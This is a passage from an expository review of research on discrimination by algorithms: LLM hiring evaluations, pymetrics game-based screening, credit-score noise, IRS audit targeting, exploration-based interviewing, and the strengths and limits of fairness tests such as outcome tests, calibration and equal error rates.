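Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) worked at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, they built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers. The profiles combined every level of skill, experience, price, reputation and other features with names that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each profile for 16 projects. A simple weighted sum of the profile's features explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Skills and experience strongly affected the scores and names had very little effect on average, but the weight given to signals of ability differed between groups.

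Phelps's model predicts this pattern when an employer thinks one group's signals are less reliable, which lowers the employer's estimates of strong applicants from that group and raises its estimates of weak ones. A name-swap test with equal numbers of strong and weak résumés could then find no average gap, even though the group's strong applicants are at a disadvantage whenever the firm hires the highest-rated candidates. The Gemini result doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work, since Hoffmann and colleagues tested one model in detail and different weights could also come from stereotypes about which skills suit whom.

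*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside a language model that tracks how expert a person seems, and shows that strengthening or weakening this pattern changes whether the model hires them. The model's hiring decisions did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the internal signals that affect those decisions did differ. Something else in the model may have offset the difference, or the difference may have been too small to change many decisions. In either case, a different prompt or a more competitive job could lead to unequal hiring.

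## Records of algorithms in use

The experiments on language models used invented applicants. A few researchers have obtained records of software used to evaluate real job seekers, borrowers and taxpayers. Most of these programs were simpler than a language model. The hiring models, credit scores and audit rules in these records didn't use race as an input, but their results still differed by race.

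### Four million job applications

Pymetrics sold hiring software to large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.2 million applications that the software screened between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and willingness to take risks. The screening works as follows:

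1. An employer chooses at least 50 people who already do the job, and pymetrics collects data on how they play the games.
2. For comparison, pymetrics takes random profiles from its database.
3. A program learns which patterns of play distinguish the employees from the random profiles.
4. The resulting model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and recommends those who score above 0.5.

The model therefore measures how closely an applicant's play resembles that of the current staff. This may be a useful signal if the staff are good at the job and their play reflects what makes them good at it. But the model could learn a style of play that is common among the staff only because of where the employer has usually recruited.

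On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications and a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those the software did not recommend.

Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio of 0.90 passes the four-fifths rule, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion from pooled data. But Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, with an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, there was adverse impact in 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of their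 applications.

Both results can be true because pooling averages the positions that have a large gap with those that have none. Suppose four positions each get 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the software recommends 58 of the white applicants for each position. It also recommends 58 Black applicants for three of the positions, but only 29 for the fourth. The pooled rates are 58% and 51%, a ratio of 0.88, while the ratio for the fourth position is 0.5. The gap in the fourth position is about as large as those in the real data, where Black applicants to the positions with adverse impact would have needed 11,513 more recommendations, or about 29 more per 100 applications, to match the most-selected group.

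When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will show a significant gap by chance. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) initially met both conditions for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. This left 82 positions (the 10.6% in the main result), about four of which may be false alarms.

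About 60% of applicants have no race on record, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They therefore expect that they undercounted the harm. They are probably right about the number of people and positions affected, but the true percentage of positions could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't.

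The records don't show why the gaps arose. Pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model, and a study it funded found that the seven models inspected were trained with a constraint for this purpose. A model that passes a check on one set of people can still fail it on later applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics had developed the models.

They also had no data on job performance. The gaps could come from real differences in a relevant skill, from games that measure some groups less accurately, or from a model that copies an employer's past preferences. Without performance data, nobody can tell these causes apart or say whether another model could have chosen equally good workers with a smaller gap. The results also may not apply to software that reads résumés.

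### Rejection by every employer

When one company screens for many employers, it may reject the same applicant for all of them. The screening software that Bommasani and colleagues studied reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful benchmark, based on each position's own rejection rate, and the share of applicants with no recommendation exceeded it for any number of applications.

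For comparison, they used callbacks from the name-swap test by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. But Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so no applicant was consistently better than another. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers that judged them separately would tend to reject some of the same people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection came from employers sharing a vendor.

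Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. However, when the simulated applicants applied only to positions related to their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people get hired whether employers use one algorithm or many, because the first employer takes its favorite candidate and the next chooses from those who remain. This is a good reason not to read the rejection figures as unemployment figures, though a shared algorithm can still keep ranking the same people last. Hedden and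 Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could make discrimination easier to find. The pymetrics study gives some support for this, since researchers could check positions at 156 employers using data from one company.

### Thin credit files

Lenders eventually learn which borrowers repay, so credit records can show whether a score is less accurate for some groups. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit reports on 50 million American consumers to property records and other data, and used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants between 2009 and 2016.

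Applicants who don't get a mortgage can't default on one, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, within two years of applying. More than 90% of applicants had some other debt.

The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. In the terms of Phelps's model, the signals for minority applicants and the poorest applicants were noisier.

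The accuracy gap could come from the scoring model or from the data. American law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score, so they must use one formula for everyone, and a formula fitted mostly to white borrowers might be less accurate for others. To test this, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 variables in the credit reports. They fitted a separate model to each group, and also tried giving the smaller group more weight in a shared model. Neither approach changed the gap much, even with machine learning.

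The contents of the files mattered much more. A person who has had few loans has a thin file, which gives a lender little information. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or never had a mortgage. Together, such differences explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap, depending on the group.

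Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Adding records of payday loans did not help. Differences between the files accounted for about half of the total gap in accuracy and the choice of model for almost none, while the rest has no firm explanation.

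Blattner and Nelson then estimated how much the noise affected approvals. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. In a model of the mortgage market, they gave minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's and left their actual default risk unchanged. The group's approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. The low initial approval rate meant that the lenders' bar was above the group's average applicant, and noise reduces approvals when the bar is that high.

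For low-income applicants, equal precision raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also exposed bad risks whom lenders had been approving. These estimates assume that quality and noise follow bell curves and that lenders interpret the scores correctly. The data behind the low-income estimate are weaker.

The lenders appeared unbiased on an outcome test, even though noisy data caused about half of the gap in approvals between minority and other applicants. Banks approve more loans shortly before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas, so Blattner and Nelson used the extra loans to study borrowers who had only just qualified. About 6.9% of the minority borrowers in this group defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others.

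A thin credit file can also stay thin, because people who can't borrow don't build a record of repayment. Lenders then know as little about them the next time they apply.

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) shows that a credit score can also help cause the defaults it predicts. It uses a 14-day cut-off in how the score counts lenders' credit checks. One more counted check lowered a person's score by an average of five points. The lower score did not make people with clean records more likely to default, but it raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people with past problems on their records. For this group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. As in Coate and Loury's model, a low expectation partly comes true, apparently because a low score makes repayment harder.

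Duarte and Fonseca also show that the scoring company's incentives depend on how it measures success. A company that wants accurate forecasts would try to limit the defaults its scores cause. But if it uses a measure like the AUC, which reflects how well the score separates defaulters from non-defaulters, it would not try to limit them, because the extra defaults make its score look better.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

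Better prediction can also widen the gap between groups. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages using both traditional statistics and machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

The gap in interest rates may be wider because a flexible model can infer a borrower's race from other facts, even if nobody enters it. The model may also capture real patterns in default risk that a simpler formula misses, and these happen to favor one group. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider gap mainly to these patterns.

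For example, suppose an old model gives every borrower a 5% risk of default, and a new one separates them into equal numbers with risks of 3% and 7%. If 60% of white borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers are in the safer half, a larger share of white borrowers get a cheaper loan. The new model is more accurate and doesn't use race, but the gap in average estimated risk between the groups grows from zero to 0.8 percentage points. If the new estimates are right, the old model missed a real difference in risk.

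This fits Blattner and Nelson's finding that machine learning barely changed the gap in accuracy. A new model can rank people differently and change the price each person pays but still be less accurate for people with thin files.

### Tax audits and the choice of target

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't collect data on taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The study covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, and results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

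The range arises because Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race. They used each taxpayer's name and neighborhood to calculate the probability that the taxpayer was Black, and then estimated the audit gap in two ways. The first method counts someone with a probability of 70% as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. In this setting the first method underestimates the gap and the second overestimates it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers found support for this in about 2.5 million returns that they matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

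Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and number of children. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than most other taxpayers. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. It also audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

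To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns. These covered all kinds of taxpayers, whereas ordinary audits reveal errors only among people the IRS suspects. They then simulated different ways of choosing which claimants to audit.

The IRS's main program for auditing these claimants targets overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The simulation selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others when it used this target, but at a lower rate than others when the target was the total amount of underreported tax.

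Suppose one person wrongly claims a child who lived elsewhere and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides business income and underpays by $6,000, made up of $1,500 in overclaimed credits and $4,500 in unpaid tax. A program that selects people by overclaimed credits alone audits the first person, while one that selects them by total underpayment audits the second. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants with the largest underpayments were disproportionately non-Black and often underreported business income. Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

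One reason to prefer the first target is that its audits cost less. The IRS conducted 94% of its audits of these claimants by mail, which is much cheaper than sending an examiner. It can ask by letter for proof of where a child lives, but unreported business income is harder to find that way. In the simulations, changing the target to total underpayment uncovered more unpaid tax but raised the cost per audit.

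The cheap audits rely on information that is cheap to obtain, and they shift some of the burden to taxpayers. Someone who doesn't answer the letter in time generally loses the benefit, and people on low incomes may have trouble understanding the letter or finding the documents. The study doesn't show that the IRS chose its target to save money. Politics also played a part, since a 1997 agreement between House Republicans and the Clinton administration preserved funding for the credit in return for tougher enforcement.

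The target may not explain the whole disparity, because the actual gap in audits was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would imply. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that some of the data, such as records used to judge who has custody of a child, may predict errors less well for one group than another. They couldn't publish a direct test of this because the IRS keeps the details of its selection program confidential.

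The cheap audits may not be good value. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that people generally report their taxes more accurately after face-to-face audits, but sometimes less accurately after audits by mail. The government may therefore lose more in revenue than it saves by auditing by mail.

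### A bonus for uncertain candidates

The IRS can audit people at random to learn about those it would normally ignore. An employer can similarly interview some candidates it knows less about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on résumés sent to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% of them after reading the résumé.

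The researchers compared the company's recruiters with two algorithms. The first was an ordinary prediction model, which selected the applicants most likely to receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. The second added a bonus for uncertainty, using the upper confidence bound that Komiyama and Noda proposed for their hiring subsidy. For example, if applicant A has a 30% chance of being hired, give or take 5 points, and applicant B has a 25% chance, give or take 15, the first algorithm ranks A higher. The second compares 35% with 40% and ranks B higher. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in, but only the second factored in the information an interview could provide when selecting applicants.

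| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters. Li and colleagues conclude that a company doesn't have to choose between diversity and quality. This is true compared with the recruiters, who did worse than the exploring model on both. A company that already uses the ordinary model would face a trade-off, at least at first. Switching to the exploring model would make the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees almost six times as large but lead to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews. The company might recover some of that loss later if the extra information improves its choices. In another simulation, Li and colleagues found that exploring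 models learned better when the quality of applicants changed over time.

The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed something promising that the data left out, but the recruiters saw largely the same résumés as the researchers and didn't meet the applicants before choosing whom to interview.

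The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. The people whom strict recruiters selected did no better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters selected, although they should have done better if recruiters could spot hidden talent. Among applicants whose chance of an interview depended on which recruiter they got, those whom the exploring model rated highly were more likely to get the job and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

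The bonus didn't require data on each applicant's group. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, the exploring model still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Removing the data mainly led it to choose more Asian and fewer white applicants. The exploring model also selected better candidates than an ordinary model with quotas for each group.

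Getting hired is an imperfect measure of quality because it depends on the company's interviewers, who may have their own biases. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of the people hired. Among these hires, the algorithms' scores seemed to match later success better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. The company did not use either algorithm to choose interviewees, so the study can't show how recruiters or applicants would have responded.

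Exploration becomes more important when many employers share one algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates, and that some employer is more likely to take a chance on an unfamiliar candidate when employers use different algorithms. If a vendor built a bonus for uncertainty into its software, all its clients could benefit from what each one learned, but each would still pay for its own interviews. Komiyama and Noda's subsidy is meant to solve this problem.

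## What each fairness test can and cannot detect

The result of an audit can depend on which test the auditor runs. Pymetrics' software passed the four-fifths rule on pooled data but failed it for about a tenth of positions. Mortgage lenders looked unbiased on an outcome test, although noisy credit files caused about half of the gap in their approvals.

The two-group screener from the standard models is useful for comparing fairness tests because we know exactly how it makes decisions. Applicants from both groups average 100 in quality, but the signal of quality is noisier for group B. The screener has no preference between the groups and interviews anyone whose estimated quality is at least 112, which requires a signal of at least 115 from an A applicant and 124 from a B applicant. Suppose it hires everyone it interviews and eventually learns their true quality.

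### Testing the screener

In a name-swap test, an auditor sends the firm two applications with a signal of 120. The firm estimates the A applicant's quality at 116 and the B applicant's at 110, so it interviews only the A applicant. The test correctly shows that the firm treats the groups differently. But the firm makes different decisions only for signals between 115 and 124, so an auditor who sent only excellent applications, with signals of 130, or only applications with signals of 110, would find no difference.

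The impact ratio is 0.5, which correctly suggests that B is losing out. But the ratio was also 0.5 for the recruiter who could read every résumé for $1 and treated everyone alike.

The firm set the same bar for both groups, an estimated quality of 112. The people it selects average 116.1 in group A and 114.9 in group B. The outcome test is misleading here because the weaker performance of the B hires is usually read as a sign that the firm set a lower bar for them.

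The test fails because it averages over everyone selected, while a difference in the bar shows up only in borderline cases. An A applicant with a signal of 115 and a B applicant with a signal of 124 both have an estimate of 112, and people like them perform equally well on average. But the firm can identify outstanding A applicants more confidently. About 14% of the selected A applicants have estimates above 120, compared with 5% of the selected B applicants, so the selected A applicants perform better on average. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

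The outcome test can also mislead when signals are equally good but the groups differ in risk. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a hypothetical example of police searches. Some white drivers have a 75% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 1% chance. For Black drivers, the figures are 50% and 1%. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. The outcome test then suggests that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same 10% standard to everyone.

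### Improving the outcome test

One solution is to study borderline cases directly, as Arnold, Dobbie and Yang did by comparing strict and lenient bail judges. This requires many decision-makers who get similar cases, and a firm with one recruiter or one algorithm doesn't have them.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a simpler method. They infer that a group faced a higher bar only if its members are selected less often and perform better once selected. This would be the case if a lender approved a smaller share of one group's applicants and those it approved repaid more often. In the screener, B applicants are selected less often but perform worse once selected, so the test is inconclusive, which is the right answer to whether the firm set different bars.

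Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is correct under one main condition. As people's estimated quality rises, the share who belong to a given group must either keep rising or keep falling. The condition held approximately in their data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops. In simulations based on those data, the test nearly always identified the right group when it reached a conclusion.

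But the condition fails when a firm can judge one group much better than the other, as in the screener example. Group A has more people with very high estimates and more with very low ones. If the firm lowers its bar to 88 for both groups, it selects 91.0% of A applicants, who average 101.6, and 95.5% of B applicants, who average 100.7. The test wrongly indicates that A applicants faced a higher bar, because they have a lower selection rate and better outcomes. The combined test is therefore least reliable where unequal information causes the unequal treatment.

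This also affects how to read the test's results for the police. Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. It suggested that 33 agencies searched Black people, and 32 searched Hispanic people, on weaker evidence than white people. Most of the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested bias against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies.

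The California results are fairly strong evidence if officers can judge the groups about equally well. Simoiu and colleagues explain that they might not, because innocent people who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to tell from guilty ones. In one of their examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit officers who discriminate against the first group by searching its members when the chance of guilt is at least 30%, but requiring 35% for the second. They fit equally well if the threshold for the second group is 25% and officers can more easily tell which of its members are guilty, in which case the officers discriminate against the second group.

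Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the standards and the spread of risk together, but it has to assume a particular shape for that spread. Gaebler and Goel warn that the results depend on this assumption.

### Hiding group membership

Now suppose the firm removes group membership from its files and requires a signal of 115 from everyone. The table compares the two rules, counting an applicant as able if their true quality is above 112. (Nothing changes for A, whose required signal was already 115.)

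| | A, either rule | B, firm uses group | B, group hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal needed | 115 | 124 | 115 |
| Applicants selected | 9.0% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| Average quality of those selected | 116.1 | 114.9 | 111.1 |
| Able applicants selected | 60% | 25% | 56% |
| Other applicants selected | 2.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% |
| Able people among those selected | 76% | 65% | 45% |

With group membership hidden, the firm now passes the name-swap test. Able B applicants do much better than before and have nearly the same chance as able A applicants. But the test is no more accurate for B than it was, so the firm also selects many more B applicants who aren't good enough. It accepts a B applicant with a signal of 115 and an expected quality of 107.5 but rejects an A applicant with a signal of 114 and an expected quality of 111. The impact ratio is 0.62, this time against A.

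The risk scores that some American courts use have a similar problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, examined COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. The score ignored sex, but women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60%. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who used the same cutoff for both sexes would have jailed some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

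An algorithm that doesn't use race can still treat equally risky people differently by race. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied a machine-learning model for New York City bail decisions that was trained without data on race or ethnicity. Its recommended release rate was 8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations.

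Proxies are one way this can happen, but removing them all isn't practical because, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, nearly every variable in a predictive model is somewhat correlated with a protected attribute, including obviously useful ones such as education in hiring. An auditor can instead refit the model without a suspect variable. If accuracy barely changes but the gap between groups shrinks, the variable was adding little except information about group membership.

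Statistical controls can hide a proxy from the auditor. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans in neighborhoods where many minority families lived. An analysis that compared Black and white applicants within the same neighborhood would show no discrimination, because the banks discriminated by choosing which neighborhoods to lend in.

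Sometimes a program needs to know a person's group to correct for someone else's bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, consider teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A program can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and weigh their letters differently, only if it knows each student's race.

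### Calibration and equal error rates

A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. The screener's estimates are calibrated, since applicants with an estimate of 112 have an average outcome of 112 in both groups. The raw signal is not calibrated, because applicants with a signal of 115 average 112 in group A and 107.5 in group B.

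The equal error rates test requires selection rates to match across groups among able applicants, and also among those who aren't able. The screener fails this test when it uses group membership, because it selects 60% of able A applicants but only 25% of able B applicants.

Both standards featured in a 2016 dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica, a news organization, reported that low-risk Black defendants were more likely than low-risk white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to be high risk whatever their race. Patty and Penn explain that ProPublica was measuring error rates and Northpointe was measuring predictive parity, which means a decision is equally informative about members of each group. Predictive parity resembles calibration but applies to a final label, such as "high risk",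 instead of a score.

Both sides could be right because the two standards usually conflict when the groups' base rates differ. A base rate is the share of a group who would do what the program is meant to predict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, a program flags 80% of the people who would reoffend and wrongly flags 20% of those who wouldn't. In the first group it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time. To raise that to 80% while still catching the same 16 people, the program could wrongly flag only 4 of the 80 who wouldn't reoffend, or 5% instead of 20%.

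Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result, and Chouldechova independently proved a related one. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as equal base rates or perfect prediction. CCC's report adds that the conflict applies to any decision process, including one that involves only people.

The base rates in the screener are equal, so the two standards need not conflict there. The firm fails the second standard because it has worse information about B. To meet both, it would need to find a better test for B or discard some of its information about A. Patty and Penn also mention later work by Reich and Vijaykumar, who show that with good enough data on both groups, a program can use calibrated scores and still make decisions with equal error rates, even when base rates differ. Some conflicts that look unavoidable may therefore result from a lack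 of information.

Researchers disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that these rates suffer from infra-marginality, just as the outcome test does, because they average over people far from the bar. Forcing them to be equal usually means holding the groups to different standards. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all. (A false positive is a person the program wrongly flags.)

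Patty and Penn argue that error rates matter because they determine what people gain by changing their behavior. In the screener, becoming able raises an A applicant's chance of selection from about 2% to 60%, but a B applicant's only from 2% to 25%. B applicants therefore have less reason to train, as in the model by Lundberg and Startz. This argument is weaker when people can't change the trait that the program measures.

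Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer that decision-makers make the most accurate estimates they can and apply the same threshold to everyone. The firm in the screener example does this when it uses group membership, and it still turns away three-quarters of able B applicants. It makes the best use of the information it has, but it also chose how much information to collect.

Calibration is a weak safeguard for the same reason. Suppose half the people in a neighborhood have a 5% risk of default and the other half 35%, and a bank ignores their incomes and gives them all a score of 20%. The score is calibrated if Black and white residents default equally often. But if the bank lends only to people with scores below 15%, it refuses everyone in the neighborhood, including the half whose risk is only 5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank could do this on purpose to avoid lending to minority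 applicants, and how a careless designer could do it by accident.

### When only selected people have outcomes

The firm in the screener example never learns whether the people it rejected were able. It can calculate that 76% of its A hires and 65% of its B hires are able, but it can't calculate that it rejected three-quarters of the able B applicants. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome a program tries to predict.

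Missing outcomes for rejected people affect some tests more than others. A name-swap test needs no outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a comparison of selection rates doesn't need them either. The outcome test needs them only for selected people. An auditor can check calibration only above the selection threshold. Error rates are the hardest to measure, because they require knowing how many able people the firm turned away.

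Selective labels can also distort the program itself. Suppose a prejudiced recruiter hired B applicants only after a flawless interview, and the firm kept their résumés but no record of the interviews. These hires did well, so a model trained to predict performance from résumés overrates future B applicants, because it can't account for the interviews. A model trained to predict whom the recruiter hired would copy the prejudice. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, attributes both results to Rambachan and Roth. Jin also shows that the model that copies the prejudice can be more profitable than the other when past prejudice was severe, so profit is a poor guide to fairness.

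*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) proposes predicting missing outcomes from those of similar people whom the firm accepted. This works if the records contain everything relevant that influenced the original choice, which they don't in the example of the unrecorded interviews. The CCC report mentions that lenders could also approve a few low-scoring applicants at random. This gives the most direct evidence, but the lender loses money when some of them default.

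An auditor can sometimes show that a program could be improved even without knowing what the outcomes would have been for the people it rejected. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider every possible set of these missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates. If the current program isn't the best available under any set, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the current program would be the best available under at least one set, the method can't rule the program out.

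Correcting for missing outcomes can make an algorithm both fairer and more accurate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used New York City's near-random assignment of judges to measure how the inputs to bail algorithms differed between groups among defendants with the same true outcomes, then removed those differences. The new algorithms no longer discriminated by this measure, and they predicted misconduct better than the originals.

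None of these methods helps if the recorded outcome is biased. If Black people are more likely than white people to be arrested for the same minor offense, a score that predicts arrests can look calibrated and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting violent crime instead, since researchers believe arrests for it are less biased.

### Discrimination at an earlier stage

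A name-swap test holds everything on the résumé fixed, including anything earlier discrimination put there or kept off it. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) distinguishes direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats people differently because of their group, from systemic discrimination, in which unequal treatment elsewhere has changed what the decision-maker sees or how well people can do the job. Total discrimination combines the two.

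A 2022 working paper gives a hypothetical example in which three economists study whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. The first gives doctors identical patient files and finds that they recommend screening slightly less often to white patients. The second has patients give identical answers to the nurse who prepares the file, and finds that Black patients get slightly fewer recommendations because the nurse describes white patients' histories in more serious terms. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds a large gap against Black patients, who are less likely to know their family's medical history. The economists disagree because each defines equally qualified patients differently. An auditor also has to choose a definition, and should state it in the audit.

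Bohren, Hull and Imas developed the iterated audit to measure systemic discrimination by testing successive decisions and how one affects the next. They first sent applications without work experience to automotive firms. According to the 2024 draft of *Systemic Discrimination*, applications with white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with Black names. They then sent applications that listed one previous job, which raised callbacks by 10 points overall. The racial gap among these applications was 4 points.

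An ordinary name-swap test of experienced applicants would find only the 4-point gap. But Black applicants are less likely to have that experience, because employers turned them down at the first stage. When Bohren, Hull and Imas included this effect, total discrimination in the second round was about twice as large. They had to estimate how many jobs applicants could apply for and how often a callback led to a job, so this result is less certain than the callback gaps.

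In the second experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for invented candidates with male and female names. Hiring managers then rated applications from men with letters written for men, women with those same letters, and women with letters written for women. They offered the first group wages 21% higher than the third. Their offers to the first and second groups did not differ significantly, so nearly all of the gap came from the letters. A firm that tested only its managers for bias would not detect this gap.

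Discrimination can also occur after the stage that an auditor tests. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* combines 12 studies that followed more than 13,000 applications through to job offers. Majority applicants got 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants but 145% more job offers, so among people who got a callback, majority applicants were about 60% more likely to get an offer. The size of the gap in callbacks was only weakly related to the size of the gap in offers among those called back.

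### Designing an audit around information costs

Most audits compare final decisions. Those decisions alone would not have revealed the unequal effort that Bartoš and colleagues recorded among German employers. If unequal attention causes the problem, an auditor should start earlier in the process, with records of which applications the firm opened, how long it spent on them and whether it asked for missing documents. Software that can look up further information about applicants should keep similar records.

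The next step is to measure how accurate the information is for each group. Comparing accuracy only among selected people is risky, because they are an unusual sample. Blattner and Nelson avoided this by using outcomes on applicants' other debts. Where no such outcome exists, an auditor can test some applicants twice and compare how much the two results differ in each group. This detects random noise but misses errors that the test repeats.

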